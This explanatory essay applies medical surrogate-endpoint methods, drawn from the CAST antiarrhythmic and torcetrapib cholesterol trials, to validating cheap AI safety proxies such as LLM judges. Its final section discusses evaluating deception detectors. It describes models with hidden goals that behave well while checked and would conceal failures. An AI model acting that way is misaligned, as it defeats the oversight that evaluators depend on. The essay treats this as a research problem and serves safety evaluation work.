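# Validating cheap proxies for costly AI safety measurements with the methods of surrogate endpoints

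## What a surrogate endpoint is and what corresponds to it in AI safety

A surrogate endpoint is a quick or cheap measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. The term comes from medicine, where trials of heart drugs have counted irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, because waiting to see which patients die takes much longer. AI developers do much the same when they use an automatic grader to score a model's answers because expert readers are slow and expensive. In both cases, someone makes a change, such as a new drug or a new way of training the model, sees the surrogate improve, and concludes that the outcome they care about would have improved too. That conclusion is sometimes wrong. Two drugs that suppressed arrhythmias after heart attacks tripled the death rate in a placebo-controlled trial, according to a talk by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming in the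 Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

Since the 1980s, medical statisticians have studied when that inference is safe. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, face the same problem but have much less experience with it.

### Endpoints, arms and treatment effects

The usual definitions come from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration and National Institutes of Health. A biomarker is a characteristic, such as blood pressure, that doctors measure as a sign of a normal bodily process, a disease process or a response to treatment. An endpoint is a precisely defined variable for statistical analysis, such as "death from any cause within a year of starting treatment" rather than just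 "death". A clinical endpoint reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. Researchers use a surrogate endpoint in place of a clinical endpoint, to predict the benefit to the patient without measuring it. The glossary grades surrogates by the strength of their evidence, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated". Even a validated surrogate is valid only for a specific benefit in a defined context.

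To learn whether a drug changes an endpoint, researchers run a randomised trial. They randomly assign patients to groups, called arms. One arm gets the drug and the other gets a placebo or the standard treatment. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything else, so if the endpoint differs between them by more than chance would explain, the drug caused the difference, which is called the treatment effect.

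Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, write Z for the treatment (1 for the new drug, 0 for the comparison), S for the surrogate and T for the outcome that matters to the patient. Every trial that measures both S and T then yields two treatment effects:

α = (average of S where Z = 1) − (average of S where Z = 0)

β = (average of T where Z = 1) − (average of T where Z = 0)

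If 8% of patients die in the drug arm and 10% in the placebo arm, β is −2 percentage points.

T is the more expensive endpoint to measure. An outcome like survival reflects many influences besides the treatment, which shrinks the effect a trial can expect to find, and small effects take many patients to detect (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*). Waiting for T is also expensive, since an extra year of a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025). Surrogates are therefore common, with estimates of the share of trials that use one as their main outcome ranging from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, 2024).

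### Individual-level and trial-level surrogacy

For S to serve as a surrogate, an intervention's effect on S must predict its effect on T. A correlation between S and T is not enough. As Fleming puts it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". One example in his Institute of Medicine talk is HIV in pregnancy. The higher a mother's count of CD4 cells (a kind of immune cell), the less likely she is to pass the virus to her child. Interleukin-2 raises the count, but Fleming said that giving it to the mother has no effect on transmission, because the count does not affect how the virus passes. Doctors can therefore use the count to predict which mothers will transmit the virus, but not to predict the drug's effect on transmission.

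Statisticians therefore distinguish two properties. Individual-level surrogacy means that S and T are associated across individual cases. On a chart with one dot per patient, with S on the horizontal axis and T on the vertical, the dots would lie along a slope. The patients need not have taken part in a trial.

Trial-level surrogacy means that effects on S predict effects on T across interventions. Checking this requires several randomised trials that measured both S and T. Each trial is one dot on a chart that plots the estimated effect on T (β) against the estimated effect on S (α). The usual summary is the trial-level R², the share of the variation in β that α explains. It is 1 if the dots lie exactly on a sloping line and 0 if α does not help predict β.

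A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare and still fail to predict how well a treatment works. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer, where some patients who take drugs before surgery have a "complete response", meaning that the pathologist finds no cancer left in the tissue. These patients had relapses and other such events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on event-free survival (a trial-level R² of 0.03). Twelve trials are few, and they compared rather different treatments, as critics of the analysis pointed out. But even at the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, an R² of 0.25, three quarters of the variation would remain unexplained.

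Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, worked better as a surrogate in a different group of breast cancer patients. Its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 across patients, and the trial-level R² was 0.85, from eight trials with 21,480 patients, after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. About six years pass before a fifth of these patients relapse or die, and about thirteen before a fifth die, so the surrogate might halve the wait. Saving seven years would be substantial, though Fleming was less impressed by a similar result in colon cancer. He remarked that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least", since relapse is already so close to death.

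S tracks T well among patients but badly across trials partly because, according to Buyse and colleagues, patients with milder disease do better on both measurements whatever drug they get. The first chart would therefore slope even if the drug had no effect. A drug can also affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate, such as a lethal side effect. Doctors may also give more aggressive treatment to a patient who has tumour left after the first round of drugs, which can erase the difference in survival that the trial was meant to find.

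*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves that individual-level and trial-level validity are logically independent, even when the individual-level condition is the strict one that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989. Suppose, for example, that drugs act on T only through S, but that each extra point of S adds a point to T in half of all trials and subtracts one in the other half. S then accounts for the drug's entire effect on T within any one trial, yet across trials a drug that raises S is as likely to lower T as to raise it. Conversely, if every drug raises T by the same amount as S, but through a separate route, α predicts β perfectly, even though S and T may be unrelated from one patient to the next.

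The bodies that decide which treatments a health system will pay for rank trial-level evidence as the most important kind, ahead of individual-level association and biological plausibility, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

### The same pieces in AI safety

Many of the AI systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from a vast amount of text. An LLM produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the likely continuations, so it can answer the same question differently on a second try.

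An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output in place of a human, following written criteria or a scoring rubric. Judges are cheaper and faster than people. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks (cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026).

The medical vocabulary then carries over like this:

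| | Medicine | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Single case | Patient | Transcript, or a whole model |
| Experiment | Randomised trial | Comparison of a system with and without a change |
| Intervention (Z) | Drug | Safety intervention, such as a training method or safeguard |
| Proxy (S) | Marker, such as an arrhythmia count | Fast score, such as an LLM judge's grade |
| Outcome (T) | Death, stroke, relief of pain | Costly measurement, such as expert review or harm in use |

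In the first row, a case can be a transcript or a whole model. If it is a transcript, individual-level surrogacy means that judge and expert agree about which transcripts are bad. If it is a model, individual-level surrogacy means that a quick test and a trusted one rank models in the same order. Schultzberg lists both among the usual ways of validating a test, but neither shows that a *change* that raises the score will improve the outcome. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that the established benchmarks for judges still present raw agreement as their headline figure. An agreement rate of 80% describes individual cases, so it belongs on the chart with one dot per case.

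Another difference is that in medicine the same patient supplies both S and T, which is often not the case in AI experiments. Schultzberg's running example is an AI agent that answers customer-support tickets (the paper uses T for the treatment and Y for the outcome). A judge scores sampled replies, and the outcome is whether the customer's problem gets solved without a hand-off to a human or a second complaint within seven days. The score is for a reply while the outcome is for a customer, so there is no natural single case on which to compare them. Trial-level surrogacy still makes sense, because each change to the agent has an effect on both the score and the outcome.

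A clinical trial can measure the true outcome, T, by counting deaths. In AI safety, T is usually harm in the world, and most experiments have to use a reference outcome instead. This is the most trusted measurement available, such as the verdict of a panel of experts, but it may be wrong.

The main obstacle to measuring T varies across the field. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, it is the expert time required. For the trusted measurement, a researcher examines one part of a network and works out what it does, and a network has a great many parts. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?* compares a tool that automates this inspection to a thermometer, which lets people find out how hot things are without touching them. The tool's score is S and the researcher's finding is T.

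Evaluation means testing how a model behaves or what it can do, usually before release. S might be the share of harmful answers on a fixed list of prompts, and T the rate of harm once the public has the model. T can be measured only after deployment, and the worst harms are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a test without harmful answers provides when harm is rare. If one model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and another once in two thousand, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers is 0.77 times as likely from the worse model as from the better. Someone who began at even odds would still put the chance of having the worse model at about 44%. By Kaur's formula, cutting the odds tenfold takes about 4,600 answers, all harmless. If both harm rates are a hundred times lower, it takes about 460,000, and every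 answer has to be graded.

Measuring some harms directly would itself be dangerous. To measure directly whether a model helps people make weapons, for example, researchers would have to run a large trial in which people try to make one with its help. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark instead tests for knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a component of it, as *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* explains.

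Oversight means checking what an AI system does and catching what it does wrong. Here S is an LLM judge's verdict on a transcript and T is the verdict of human experts, which *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) calls the gold standard but prohibitively costly. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe how substituting S for T goes wrong. Judges frequently score longer and more elaborate answers higher regardless of quality. A team compares two configurations of a product and ships the one the judge scores higher, and users hate it. The judge may have been right about most single answers, but it misjudged the effect of a change that made answers longer.

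### Who has drawn the parallel

The comparison is recent. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) presented clinical trials and aircraft testing as models for AI evaluation in general. By the end of that year, Landesberg and Narayan were explicitly treating judge scores as surrogates. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, connect the statistics of surrogate outcomes to newer methods that combine many machine predictions with a few true labels. They also note that a blood test adds a new observation of the patient, whereas a model's prediction only reworks information the researcher already had.

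Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, ask when an LLM's answers can replace human participants in an experiment. In their test on news headlines, the raw LLM answers recovered only 39% of the treatment effect on people, though flexible calibration against human data closed the gap. They conclude that the assumptions behind this substitution are hardest to justify where LLMs promise the greatest benefit, which is close to Fleming's complaint about colon cancer. All three work at Spotify, and much of the statistical work so far concerns similar products. A firm with such a product can pay for a real experiment on its users when in doubt, but a developer worried about a rare catastrophe does not have that option.

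There is less work on safety itself. Following surrogate-endpoint theory, Kaur holds that a proxy supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. The Surrogate Science Project promotes the study of proxies across medicine, economics and AI. Its examples include LLM judges, the use of a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can test safety measures on them.

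## How trusted markers misled doctors: antiarrhythmics and cholesterol drugs

The two heart drugs in Fleming's example were encainide and flecainide. In the 1980s, American doctors gave them to people who had survived a heart attack and still had extra heartbeats. The drugs got rid of most of the extra beats, so doctors assumed their patients would live longer. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

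### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Doctors had good reason to expect the opposite, because they had a plausible mechanism, a strong correlation and drugs that worked on the marker, extra heartbeats. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system, and the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, may then contract before it has finished filling. An account quoted in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricle quivers and pumps almost no blood. In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman report that frequent extra beats after a heart attack were associated with a fourfold higher death rate.

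Doctors also had some warnings. Earlier trials of antiarrhythmic drugs had not shown a reduction in sudden deaths. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease. In a 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the cardiologist James Maloney wrote that advertisements in medical journals played down this danger. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by the time the results came out.

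A small pilot study had confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats and had found no major toxicity. Pratt, Hallstrom and colleagues report in *Avoiding interpretive pitfalls when assessing arrhythmia suppression* that it followed 502 patients for a year, with only 100 on placebo and the rest on one of four drugs. In that year, 19% of the placebo patients had a serious event such as death or heart failure, so a drug would have had to do a great deal of harm before anyone noticed.

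CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Before randomization, each patient went through a run-in period, trying one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine). Patients continued only if one of the drugs suppressed at least 80% of their extra beats. Those whose arrhythmias got worse, or who could not tolerate the drugs, left at this point. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and gone on to the main comparison, according to the CAST Investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators randomly assigned these patients either to keep taking the drug that had worked or to take a matching placebo.

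So the marker had already responded to the drugs in every patient in the comparison. Patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had failed to control therefore could not explain the result. The run-in had also removed the patients whom the drugs had visibly made worse.

The designers expected the drugs to help. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients and to use a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only benefit, since demonstrating harm was not the trial's main purpose. The independent safety board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the designers had proposed. It also set a boundary for harm, a difference in deaths large enough to make the board consider stopping the trial. In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled "Drug X" and "Drug Y". There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The members chose not to find out which group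 was which. These 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number they expected by the end, and the trial was about long-term use, so they agreed to meet again in six months.

As DeMets and Friedman point out, the September figures had already crossed the boundary for harm, but they were incomplete. If the board had first collected the missing death reports from clinics, the count would have been 10 against 22, which was still bad but inside the boundary. The gap then widened quickly, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide.

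By then, 56 of the 730 patients on those two drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months. This was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Fleming's "tripled" is a round figure between this ratio and the ratio of 3.6 for fatal arrhythmias and cardiac arrests alone.

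In the final count, 63 of 755 patients in the drug group had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, against 26 of 743 in the placebo group. NEJM Journal Watch describes all of these patients as having died, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reproduce shows that doctors revived seven in the drug group and one in the placebo group. That leaves 56 deaths against 25, which hardly changes the conclusion.

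Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmias, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. But more patients on the drugs also died of shock after a new heart attack (11 against 3), according to the abstract of the final paper, reprinted in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators could not explain either finding. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes the deaths to scar tissue and to a blood supply that was still poor after the heart attack, neither of which is measured by counting extra beats.

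Other symptoms would not have revealed the harm either. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-fatal arrhythmias caused by the drugs were about equally common in both groups. Comparing treated patients with those in older studies would have hidden part of the harm, because CAST's patients were unusually healthy. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) notes that only 3.9% of patients on placebo died within a year, which is low compared with earlier studies of heart attack survivors.

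The third drug, moricizine, suppressed extra beats less well, so fewer patients had taken it, and its early results were slightly favourable. The investigators continued with moricizine alone but changed the run-in. In the first trial, every patient had taken an active drug during the run-in, so when deaths in that period looked higher than expected, there was no placebo group to compare them with. This time the investigators randomly assigned patients to moricizine or placebo from the first day. During the two-week run-in, 17 patients died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest on moricizine, against 3 on placebo. The board recommended stopping the trial in July 1991, when the chance of finding a long-term benefit had fallen below 10%. The moricizine result also suggests that the original comparison may have understated the harm from encainide and flecainide, since it left out anyone the drugs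 killed during the run-in.

The marker also misses treatments that work. Maloney noted in 1989 that beta blockers, an older kind of heart drug, improve survival in heart attack patients with arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. Ranking drugs by the beat count would have placed encainide above beta blockers.

CAST led to a prominent warning against flecainide for people with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* considers that warning justified, but argues that doctors then wrongly extended the result to other kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

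### Torcetrapib

CAST took 22 months from the first enrolment to the decision to stop the two drugs. It was that quick because about one in thirteen patients on the drugs died. The trial in the next case needed ten times as many patients.

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles called lipoproteins. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) tend to have more heart disease, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) tend to have less, so the two are called "bad" and "good" cholesterol. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL. Some people in Japan have extremely high HDL because they genetically lack CETP, which suggested that a drug to block the protein would raise HDL in other people. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) describes the great anticipation that followed when this proved true. Torcetrapib, the leading drug of this type, improved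 both of these trusted markers. It raised HDL by 60–100% in early human studies and lowered LDL by up to 25%, according to *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* (Funder, 2009).

The outcome trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, one of the statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. Investigators planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years, but the safety board recommended stopping after a median of 550 days, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010). By then, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 of those not taking it, MDedge reported.

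After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group. Yet in the trial's final analysis, patients on torcetrapib had died at 1.58 times the rate of the control group (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, were 25% more frequent. The absolute difference in deaths was small, at 1.2% of patients on torcetrapib against 0.8% of the control group. In a trial of 1,000 people, split evenly between the groups, that would be about six deaths against four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

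The investigators left two explanations open. One was that torcetrapib caused harm through an effect unrelated to CETP. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, rose by 5.4 mm Hg in the torcetrapib group and by 0.9 in the other group. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt and lose potassium. A cholesterol test doesn't detect either change. Later laboratory work, which Funder describes, strengthened this explanation. Torcetrapib made human adrenal tumour cells release aldosterone, and experiments with related molecules showed that a compound could do this without blocking CETP.

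The other explanation was that blocking CETP is itself harmful. CETP is part of the main route that returns cholesterol from HDL to the liver, so blocking it might raise HDL cholesterol while slowing the removal of cholesterol from the body. Blocking CETP also changes the make-up of HDL particles, which have a role in fighting infection. Rader thought that torcetrapib's side effects had probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths but found the deaths from other causes harder to explain. Cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 in the comparison group, while infections killed nine patients on torcetrapib and none in the comparison group.

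Comparing patients within the torcetrapib group did not settle the question. Those whose blood pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%), which seems to rule out blood pressure as the cause of the harm. Those whose potassium fell further died more often, which again suggests aldosterone. Those whose HDL rose more had fewer major cardiovascular events, which would make HDL look like an excellent marker. These comparisons are weak evidence, because patients were randomly assigned to torcetrapib but not to changes in blood pressure, potassium or HDL. As in the breast cancer trials, the marker, here HDL, still distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk patients, even within a group that the drug was harming.

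### Later HDL drugs, and why LDL did better

If torcetrapib failed only because of its side effects, a drug of the same type without them should have reduced cardiovascular events. Dalcetrapib, the next drug of this type to have an outcome trial, did not reduce them, but it was a weak test of this idea because it raised HDL by only 30% and left LDL unchanged.

Evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, showed no sign of torcetrapib's effects on blood pressure and aldosterone. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that compared it with a placebo in 12,092 patients in 36 countries. In patients on evacetrapib, HDL rose by 133% and LDL fell by 31%. A cardiovascular event occurred in 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo (hazard ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.11), and the trial ended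 early, after three years, for lack of benefit. Evacetrapib did not raise the death rate, so torcetrapib's harm probably came from something particular to that molecule. But even without torcetrapib's side effects, improving both cholesterol markers did not reduce cardiovascular events.

Surprisingly, even the fall in LDL did not help. Kausik Ray, a cardiovascular researcher at Imperial College London, gives a rule of thumb in an interview with Campbell (2026), *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, that each 38 mg/dL of LDL lowering cuts cardiovascular risk by 22%. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 30 mg/dL compared with placebo, so by that rule events should have fallen by roughly 18%. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 9%. However, patients took the drug for a median of only 26 months, and lower LDL may take longer to have its full effect.

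A fourth drug of this type, anacetrapib, did produce a benefit. In the REVEAL trial, which followed about 30,000 patients for four years, the drug roughly doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9%. That is about the reduction one would expect from its modest effect on LDL and similar particles, without any contribution from the rise in HDL.

Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL in large doses, was the second most effective HDL-raising treatment when torcetrapib failed, according to a cardiologist whom MDedge interviewed. It works differently from the CETP drugs, so it provided a separate test of the HDL theory. The largest trial, HPS2-THRIVE, tested niacin combined with a drug against flushing in some 25,000 people for about four years. The combination did not significantly reduce heart attacks and strokes, and serious side effects were more common among people who took it. In 2017,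 Lincoff and colleagues wrote that treatments that raise HDL had not been shown to reduce cardiovascular risk, although HDL still predicted who would have a heart attack, even among people on statins.

LDL has a much better record, though it took time to build. In his Institute of Medicine talk, Fleming described a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. The treatments lowered LDL by about 10%. Deaths from heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not improve. Statins, a different kind of drug, later lowered LDL by about 30%, and the reduction began to predict better survival.

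Since then, Ray says, drugs that lower LDL by five different pathways have reduced cardiovascular events. 2 Minute Medicine's *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results* (2026) reports that inclisiran did so too in November 2026. The earlier results are why US regulators could approve enlicitide in July 2026, before anyone knew whether it prevents heart attacks. Enlicitide is a pill that lowers LDL by more than half by blocking the protein PCSK9. Ray defends the approval partly by arguing that the drug does exactly what its designers intended, but so did torcetrapib. Ray's better argument is that injected antibodies against PCSK9 had already lowered LDL and reduced cardiovascular events.

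The history has also changed how cardiologists present CETP blockers. At a 2025 conference, Erin Michos of Johns Hopkins argued for using them to lower LDL in high-risk patients who cannot reach their targets (Buzby, 2025, *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*). A trial of the newest one, obicetrapib, again uses the change in LDL as its main endpoint.

The most recent of these failures is hard to explain as mistaking correlation for causation. Lipoprotein(a) is a particle similar to LDL, and people who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks. Genes are fixed at conception, before any heart disease, so this is better evidence of causation than an ordinary correlation. The drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by 78% in a trial of more than 8,300 patients, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). After almost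 five years of follow-up, 12.3% of patients on the drug had suffered a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1% on placebo.

The cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde, quoted in SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), thinks that having high lipoprotein(a) all one's life is very different from lowering it at 60, when the arteries are already damaged. Ray still believes that the particle causes heart disease. Both may be right, because the patients in the trial already had cardiovascular disease, and the drug might still help younger people with healthier arteries. Finding out would take another long trial, which the genetic evidence cannot replace.

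### Practical lessons

Anyone who relies on a proxy should deliberately look for harm. It helps to decide before the first results arrive what difference would stop the experiment. It also helps to report bad outcomes within days to the people who decide, since a few late reports would have moved CAST's results back across its stopping boundary. The comparison should start with the first exposure to the intervention and include the cases that respond badly. An AI team that discards the training runs in which a safety score got worse, and then studies harm only in the remaining models, repeats the flaw in CAST's original run-in.

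A proxy's good record is most useful when a new intervention changes the proxy in the same way as the old ones did. Fleming said that ideally he would validate each marker separately for each class of drugs. Before torcetrapib, lipids seemed to have passed an even harder test, since quite different kinds of treatment had changed lipid levels and reduced heart disease. "Thank goodness we had clinical endpoint studies," he said. A new way of changing the proxy is therefore a reason to repeat the measurement that the proxy replaces, even if the proxy has worked for years.

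The timing of the costly measurement also matters. Pfizer tested torcetrapib against deaths and heart attacks before putting it on the market, so the harm was limited to trial participants. Encainide and flecainide were already in wide use when the test came, and in April 1989 doctors had to contact their patients and reconsider each prescription.

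## First step: stating the outcome, the interventions and the decision

Before testing a proxy, researchers should write down the decision it will serve, the reference outcome, the intervention class, the population and the risk of error they can accept. Whether the proxy is good depends on these choices. LDL cholesterol, for example, is a valid surrogate for cardiovascular deaths when the drug is a statin. It seems to predict these deaths less well for fibrates, another class of lipid drug, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

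### Context of use

FDA, the US drug regulator, qualifies a marker for one stated purpose, which it calls the context of use. FDA's *Context of Use* prescribes a statement that gives the marker's category and then how drug developers will use it. One example is a safety marker for detecting sudden kidney damage from drugs in male rats, a purpose that does not include female rats or people.

How much evidence a marker needs depends on its purpose. FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* gives the example of total kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease. Researchers may use it, along with age and a measure of kidney function, to choose patients for a trial, and for that it only has to predict who will get worse. Using it to judge whether a drug works would require evidence that drugs which change the volume also protect the patient. A developer who lacks the data for a broad use can start with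 a limited one while collecting more evidence.

FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists ten common faults in context of use statements. Some statements cover many diseases and patient groups, some combine several uses, and some name no population. An AI benchmark has much the same faults if its makers describe it only as a measure of "safety".

Measuring an outcome directly in one population can sometimes justify relying on a proxy in another. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* allows bone density as the main endpoint for osteoporosis drugs in men, but only after the drug has proved effective against spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. Similarly, an AI developer could use expert review to test a new safeguard on one model, then rely on a judge's score for closely related models.

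The decision matters because it determines how much harm a wrong prediction can do. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy at Meta that predicts which changes to a chat assistant will increase user engagement. The team uses it to choose which changes to test first in a real experiment, then uses the experiment's results to decide what to launch. A wrong prediction therefore wastes a slot in the testing queue. If the team used the proxy to decide what to launch, the same mistake would affect users.

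Li and colleagues froze their proxy before the test experiments ran. In 113 comparisons it never predicted the wrong direction, while the raw classifier score inside it did so 31 times. But they did not decide in advance how to analyze the results or how to split them by model capability, so their finding that the proxy works best when the two versions differ in capability should be tested again on new experiments.

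Schultzberg proposes a three-way rule based on a tolerable risk, α, that the team chooses. The team releases a change if, given its score, the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most α. It drops the change if the chance of an improvement is at most α, and runs a real experiment in all other cases. In an illustration with a customer-support agent and α at 10%, the team releases changes that raise the judge's score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02, which settles only a fifth of the changes. The rule also does not distinguish a slight loss from a disaster, so a safety team should specify the size of the harm as well as its tolerable probability.

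The team should define the intervention class before it looks at the data. Schultzberg constructs two classes of changes where the score does not predict the outcome within either class, yet the squared correlation is 0.81 when the two are pooled. This can happen if one kind of change tends to do well on both measurements and the other badly on both. A release rule fitted to the pooled data with a target error rate of 5% had an error rate of 10.6% in the weaker class.

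In AI, the population includes the software around the model as well as the users. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical assistants built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once, while the other is instructed to ask first about medical history, current medicines and allergies. Testing the model alone would give both assistants the same score. A fix that works for one model also may not work for another. In an experiment with 180 transcripts, instructions meant to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's.

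### Which claim the evidence supports

Health agencies sort the evidence for a surrogate into three levels. Level 3, the weakest, is a plausible mechanism, level 2 is individual-level surrogacy, and level 1 is trial-level surrogacy. For level 1, the trials should match the new case in disease, class of treatment, stage of treatment and comparison drug. The rate at which the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood has evidence at all three levels. Nobody reaches kidney failure without this loss, the loss predicts failure in individual patients, and the trial-level R² is 0.97. The surrogate used for the antiarrhythmic drugs had evidence only at levels 3 and 2.

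Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an AI evaluation valid. They correspond roughly to the medical levels:

| Claim | What one compares | Usual evidence | Nearest medical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Single outputs | A judge agrees with human labels | 2 |
| Cross-system | Whole models | A benchmark and human raters rank models alike | 2 |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | Proxy and outcome for the same user | 2, in a stricter form |
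| Trial-level | Changes to a system | Effects of many past changes on both measurements | 1 |

Only trial-level evidence supports releasing a change on the judge's score alone. A judge can agree closely with humans and still get the direction of a change wrong. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the judge correctly labels 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. A change to the system raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but it also alters their style, and the judge now correctly labels only 87% of the good ones. The judge's score falls by 0.25 points, although it still labels roughly 91% of all replies correctly. Scoring more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its direction.

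If a judge agrees with experts about individual transcripts from a given system, the experts can still use it to decide which of that system's transcripts to read first.

### When nobody can observe the outcome

A tool for detecting hidden goals in a model has no obvious outcome to predict. Catastrophes that have not happened yet can't be counted, and a model with a hidden goal may behave well for as long as anyone is checking.

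Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples they would need to evaluate such a detector. They are interested in strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve something. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, they know what it does but not whether it is trying to make her believe anything false. The wrong answers may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead. If researchers instead ask a model to act as a dishonest character, it may only be playing the part. A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe, so that an apparent lie is sincere.

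One way to investigate is to vary what the model knows about its listener and see whether its behaviour adapts. Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door to be let out to play. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. But testing each behaviour this way takes time, and labelling thousands of transcripts would take a great deal of it.

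In practice, researchers have to choose a reference outcome that they can observe. Incidents in deployment prove that a failure can happen, and a developer who searches systematically and knows how often people use the system can estimate how often the failure happens. But an incident is logged only if somebody notices it, so an empty log is weak evidence against any failure that a model would conceal. Smith and colleagues expect examples of deception "in the wild" to have mostly the same labelling problems as constructed ones.

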